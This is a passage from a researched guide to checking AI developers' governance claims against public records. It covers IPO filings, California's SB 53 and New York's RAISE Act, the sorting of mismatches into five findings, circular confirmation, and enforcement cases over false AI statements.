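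Anthropic's draft stayed private for almost five months, from 1 June to 26 October, and trading began 24 days after the public filing. Its drafts should now be on EDGAR under form type DRS. Comparing them with the final prospectus could show whether Anthropic changed its description of the Trust after SEC staff commented.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI appears not to have released a public version of its draft. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that it expected to be ready for a public offering in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) narrows that to the first half of the year. If OpenAI's shares began trading on the last day of June 2027, after a road show of a week or so, the public filing would be due in early June. If OpenAI dropped the plan,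 no rule would force it to publish the draft.

The public filing could resolve several questions that the restructuring left open. OpenAI Group promised to set up audit, compensation and nominating committees of independent directors, but Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that they exist. A registration statement would have to describe any such committees. The SEC also generally requires companies to attach important contracts with the large stockholders they name. The Foundation is one of those stockholders, so OpenAI would probably have to file the contract that gives the SSC its approval right. OpenAI might be able to leave out the written consent because it is an internal document of the Foundation.

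A share offering can also change the governance arrangements it discloses. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's power over the board and the SSC's contractual rights will survive a listing. It also calls on the Foundation to publish its written approval if the offering involves a step that needs its consent, such as creating new stock with the right to vote for directors.

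### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor approved the original bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) by Wiley, another law firm.

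The main duties in both laws apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Published safety framework describes "internal governance practices" | The same, but "in detail" |
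| Ownership | Nothing | A statement to the state that names large owners |
| False statements | Ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the framework | The same ban, plus a penalty for false information in the ownership statement |
| Highest penalty for breaking the ban | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
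| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for staff who handle the most serious safety risks | None |

The governance practices in a framework are the ones that ensure the company follows its own safety procedures. Neither law requires a developer to name its directors, publish its bylaws or explain who elects its board. A framework could meet the requirement by describing a group of managers who review models, without mentioning the board.

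The commitments in a company's framework have more legal force than a blog post. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to follow its own framework. The developer must also publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. If its framework required a board committee to approve every release, it could not drop that rule quietly, the way xAI dropped its benefit status.

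The ban on false statements covers only some governance claims. "Our safety committee can stop a dangerous model" is arguably a statement about managing catastrophic risk, so a developer could break the law by saying this when it is false. "We are a public benefit corporation" and "our nonprofit owns 26%" are about legal form and ownership, so the ban probably does not cover them, though other laws against deception might.

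Both laws also excuse a statement that was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. California's lawmakers added this exception during debate on the bill. A State Assembly analysis lists it among several changes that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Honest mistakes deserve some protection, but the exception means that a state has to show more than a mismatch between a company's statement and its documents.

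Under a new ownership rule in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. A privately held developer must name everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did at any time in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly listed, the threshold is 50%. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the facts change materially.

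OpenAI's statement would therefore have to name the Foundation, Microsoft and any other holder of at least 5%. The law does not require percentages, so unless the office's form asks for them, the statement might not show whether the Foundation still holds 22% to 24%. The law also does not require the statement to list each holder's votes or share class, which determine who controls the board.

Anthropic became a listed company six weeks before the law takes effect, so it will have to name only holders of 50% or more, and it probably has none. If it had stayed private, it would have to name Amazon and Google. The SEC's tables of large holders may leave out both companies too, so a reader might have to rely on Amazon's and Alphabet's own reports.

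The law leaves unclear whether the public will see the ownership statements. The office must publish a list of developers that have filed, without their contact details. That exclusion would be unnecessary if the list contained only company names, so the legislature may have expected the office to publish more. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts safety incident reports and certain risk assessments from the state's public-records law, but not the ownership statements. Someone could therefore request one in 2027, although the office might cite a general exemption for trade secrets or personal privacy.

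The penalty for failing to file, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The office can also write rules requiring developers to report or publish more if it decides that this would help safety and transparency. Those rules could require a developer to disclose what powers its safety committee has.

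SB 53 also bars developers from punishing employees who handle critical safety risks if they report a serious danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general or federal authorities. Such an employee could report, for example, that a committee described in the framework never meets. The protection does not cover giving documents to the press, and the reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From 2027, the attorney general will publish only anonymous totals and summaries.

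Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports and share what comes through it with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. At OpenAI, the directors in question are probably the board of OpenAI Group, not the Foundation's, although the SSC's chair receives what that board receives. If directors later claim that nobody warned them, these quarterly reports could prove otherwise in court.

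### Reasons for keeping documents private

Companies can also publish documents voluntarily, as Microsoft does with the charters of its board committees. When OpenAI's nonprofit stopped giving out its governing documents, it cited industry practice. That reason presents OpenAI as typical but doesn't explain what harm publication would do.

Companies have better reasons to withhold some documents. An investors' rights agreement belongs partly to the investors and often contains a confidentiality clause, so the company may need their consent to publish it. Commercial contracts contain prices that would help competitors. A safety committee's minutes could describe weaknesses in a model that attackers could use, and directors might speak less openly if they expected outsiders to read the minutes.

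Listing its shares would force OpenAI to disclose far more. The company's stated reason for not rushing to do so is that staying private would probably make some of its plans easier, though it did not name them. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said that the company is already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", for instance in how it measures revenue. ABC News also quotes her as saying that once a company is public, "people are checking your balance sheet".

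Not For Private Gain argues that the public is the beneficiary of OpenAI's nonprofit and needs to know whether the committee's rights are real. Those rights come from a contract, so OpenAI could clarify them by publishing the relevant passage. The group also asks for an account of when and how the committee has used its authority, but not for its full minutes.

The critics have the better argument about documents that set out who can decide what. A clause that gives a committee the right to approve releases need not contain prices or technical secrets. Anthropic attached its trust and investor agreements to its registration statement and blacked out sensitive terms in its commercial contracts, so partial publication is practical, although Anthropic did it as part of a share offering. SB 53 similarly lets a developer remove trade secrets and security details from the documents it publishes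 under the law, but the developer must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

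## Deciding what a mismatch shows and reporting it

An announcement and a public record can disagree without anyone having lied. They may describe different companies or dates, or an unpublished document may explain the difference. A checker who finds a mismatch should first confirm that it is real, then decide what kind it is. Before publishing, the checker should get the company's reply and a lawyer's reading of any disputed clause.

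### Is the mismatch real?

The record has to be about the same legal entity as the claim. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought by four advocacy groups against five AI developers over the dangers of their models, names seven defendants. It lists OpenAI as both OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation, and SpaceX as both SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC and SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. A filing by one SpaceX entity can't disprove a claim about the other.

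The company's statement and the public record also have to cover the same period. OpenAI's tax return for 2024, for example, can't contradict an announcement about a director who joined in the summer of 2025, even though Altman signed the return in November 2025.

The checker also needs the latest amendment. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and had amended it twice by 10 November. The advocacy groups' complaint, from the same week, cites the second amendment by number, date and page, so readers can find the exact text. The final prospectus came after both amendments. For charters, an up-to-date filing history from Delaware costs another $20 and is worth buying before publishing a finding.

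Sometimes the record is the wrong kind of document. Critics who compared OpenAI's tax returns noticed that the word "safely" had disappeared from its mission statement, but the nonprofit's legal purpose is stated in its certificate of incorporation.

### Five possible findings

If the mismatch survives these checks, one of five findings should fit.

| Finding | Test | Known case |
|---|---|---|
| False when made | A record that was correct on the date of the statement contradicts it | xAI told a court in November 2024 that it was a benefit corporation, six months after giving up that status |
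| True when made, now outdated | The statement was accurate on its date, but the fact has changed | Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that directors appointed by the Trust were a majority of its board, and one of them resigned in May |
| True but incomplete | The statement is accurate but omits a fact that would change a reader's conclusion | OpenAI writes that its Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time, but other stockholders can remove some of them too |
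| True in form but not in effect | The legal right exists, but there is evidence that it has not produced the result it implies | Throughout 2025 Anthropic's Trust had the right to elect three of five directors, but it never had more than two on the board |
| Not decidable from public records | The document that would settle the matter is private | OpenAI says its safety committee can halt releases, but the published words of the committee's mandate cover only "overseeing and reviewing" |

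"False when made" doesn't mean the company lied. A lie requires someone who knew the statement was false, and a register can't show what anyone knew. "xAI misstated its legal form in a court filing" is a fair sentence, but "xAI lied to the court" would need evidence that someone knew, such as an email.

Each repetition of a claim needs its own finding. A company that called itself a benefit corporation in 2023 and again in 2025 may have been right only one of those times. An old web page is harder to judge because the company may have forgotten about it. The fairest approach is to call the page outdated, and to use "false when made" only if the company repeated the claim or edited that part of the page after the fact had changed.

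Every sentence leaves something out, so the label "true but incomplete" should apply only when the missing fact would change the answer to a question the sentence raises. OpenAI's sentence about replacing directors raises the question of who can remove them, and the answer includes other stockholders. But a notice about a new director isn't incomplete just because it leaves out the company's share classes.

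"True in form but not in effect" is the easiest finding to misuse, because a critic can say it of any power that nobody has used yet. The overlap between OpenAI's two boards is a good reason to doubt that the Foundation would dismiss the company's directors, but it doesn't show that the power has no effect. To reach this finding, a checker would need evidence of an occasion when the Foundation's directors wanted to use the power and couldn't, or of a result that should have followed and didn't.

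The finding and the grade are separate but related. If only an unfiled document could show whether a statement is true, the finding will normally be "not decidable", unless the document leaks or someone describes it under oath.

### Circular confirmation

Two sources that agree may both have taken the fact from the same place, in which case their agreement shows only that they copied it correctly.

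Automated fact-checking can have the same weakness. A language model that compares a wiki's entry on Anthropic's Trust with Anthropic's announcement can show only whether the wiki reported the announcement accurately. If the announcement contained a mistake and the wiki repeated it, the model would mark the mistake as correct.

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true. Checking it against the company's own announcement should leave that estimate at 80%, because the announcement will agree with the claim whether it is true or false. Now suppose a separate record would agree with a true claim 99% of the time and with a false one 10% of the time. If that record agrees, the probability rises to 0.8 × 0.99 / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 98%.

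A model can also detect when a source doesn't support a claim. In April 2026, Longterm Wiki, a website that uses a language model to check its entries against sources, tested the claim that the Trust controlled three of five board seats in November 2024 and marked it "unverifiable". The only source was Anthropic's announcement of September 2023, which describes a plan to reach a majority within four years. The verdict was right, because a plan from 2023 can't show what had happened by late 2024, and missing evidence doesn't prove the claim false.

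A person could have taken the check further. Anthropic's charter supports the claim if "controlled" means the Trust had the right to elect three directors. If it means three directors elected by the Trust were serving, the claim is false, because Kreps was the only one at the time. When a claim seems "unverifiable", the checker should therefore look for a better source and, often, split the claim.

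A checker can find circular confirmation by asking how each source's author knew the fact. Identical phrases and shared errors are warning signs. For example, OpenAI's lawyers apparently copied a description of xAI from the complaint they were answering. Government documents can be circular too. California's memorandum, for instance, relies in places on what OpenAI told the attorney general.

A source's ties to the company also matter. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI safety law, lists 13 authors, including Cuéllar, the former trustee who joined Anthropic as an executive three months before the report came out. A checker shouldn't count the report as a wholly outside view of Anthropic, though this tie doesn't make it wrong.

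A company's charter or registration statement can add evidence beyond its blog post, even though the company wrote all three, because the filings have legal force.

### A lawyer's reading and the company's reply

You can understand most facts in a register without a lawyer, but you often need one for clauses about consent, removal and amendment. Stein-Perlman and loops, neither of whom is a corporate lawyer, read Anthropic's charter carefully and struggled to work out whether stockholders could weaken the Trust's shares without its agreement.

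The lawyer should know the law of the company's home state and get the whole document, because a definition 20 pages away can reverse the meaning of a clause. Useful questions include:

- What is the most plausible reading under which the company's statement is true?
- Does state law add a right or a vote that the document doesn't mention?
- Does the answer depend on a contract that isn't public?

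If competent lawyers still disagree about the meaning, the right finding is usually "not decidable", with both readings explained, because only a court can settle the question for good.

The company should then get a chance to reply. In a good request, the researcher quotes the claim, attaches the record, states the provisional finding and asks a question that a document could answer. "Which clause lets the committee stop a release?" is better than "Is your committee really independent?" The company needs time to ask its lawyers, probably several working days for a technical clause.

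A company's reply is also a governance claim, so it needs its own grade. It can still be very useful, as when OpenAI told WIRED that it had stopped giving out internal documents in 2022, which gave checkers a date to compare with its tax returns. If a company responds by changing its website, the checker should keep copies of both versions and report the change.

A company's silence is weak evidence, because companies ignore questions for many reasons. Even officials with legal powers can struggle to get answers. In its November 2026 lawsuit, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A writer should report only that the company did not respond by a given date.

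### Penalties for false statements

US authorities have punished several companies and executives for false statements about AI. The cases in the table come from *The First Real Test*, a mid-2026 survey by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and from two SEC notices: SEC (2024) on the investment advisers and *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) on Nate.

| Company | Statement at issue | Outcome |
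|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and offered expert AI forecasts | $175,000 penalty |
| Kubient, an advertising company | Its AI had analysed huge amounts of data and caught far more fraud than rival products | Former chief executive sentenced to a year and a day in prison |
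| Nate, a shopping app | Its AI completed purchases without human help | Founder pleaded not guilty; no trial by mid-2026 |

Other SEC cases fit the same pattern. Donahue (2026) describes one over misleading statements about a product called Presto Voice. BCLP's *Artificial Intelligence Stays in the SEC’s Cross Hairs* covers a startup, Destiny Robotics, that raised $141,000 while exaggerating what its humanoid robot and hologram assistant could do.

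All these cases are about what a product could do or how a firm used AI. Global Predictions' description of itself as "regulated" comes closest to a governance claim, because it concerns the firm's legal status. But the firm was an investment adviser rather than an AI developer, and the description was not about its board, owners or legal form.

**As of early December 2026, no regulator or court is known to have penalised an AI developer for a false governance claim.** A small settlement could have gone unnoticed.

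Two large lawsuits against OpenAI came closer. Musk's $150 billion claim (Tabios, 2026) failed because he sued too late, so there was no ruling on whether OpenAI had misled anyone about its structure. California's lawsuit, which seeks civil penalties, does concern misleading statements. The Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public of secure test environments and robust monitoring while breaking its own internal policies. These statements concern safety practices, not who sits on a board or what a committee can stop, and the court has not yet ruled on them.

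The lack of penalties doesn't show that governance claims are accurate. Securities law punishes false statements that matter to investors, and it is easier to show that investors cared whether a product worked than that they cared about a committee's powers. Until 2026 the best-known AI startups were also private, and their large investors could read the contracts themselves.

That may change now that Anthropic and SpaceX have filed registration statements. David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, said in October that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures and that its main concern was accuracy about "material information" (Prentice, 2026). Investors feared an AI bubble at the time, so the SEC may look at spending and deals between AI companies before it looks at boards. The SEC's enforcement actions also fell to 348 in the year to September, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers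 Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), although the agency's leaders say they don't measure success by that number.

Investors can also sue without the SEC. Quinn Emanuel cites a count of seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. A false statement in a prospectus about who controls the company could lead to such a lawsuit, but investors would have to show that the statement was important to them.

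### The claims log

A log with one entry per statement lets someone else repeat the check and shows when it needs updating. This entry covers Anthropic's claim about its board from April 2026.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Wording | Trust-appointed directors "now make up a majority of the Board" |
| Entity | Anthropic, PBC (Delaware) |
| Date of claim | 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined the board |
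| Record | Charter, for the Trust's right to elect directors; S-1 of 26 October 2026 and its amendments, for the directors then serving; Anthropic's own notices, for Jay Kreps, who had already left |
| Grade | Partly settled, because the evidence about Kreps comes only from company notices |
| Finding | True when made, outdated since Kreps resigned in May 2026 |
| Company's reply | Not yet requested. Question to send: has the Trust filled Kreps's seat, and if so, when? |
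| Check again | When Anthropic reports a new director on Form 8-K, and no later than 30 April 2027, when information about its directors is due in a proxy statement or annual report |
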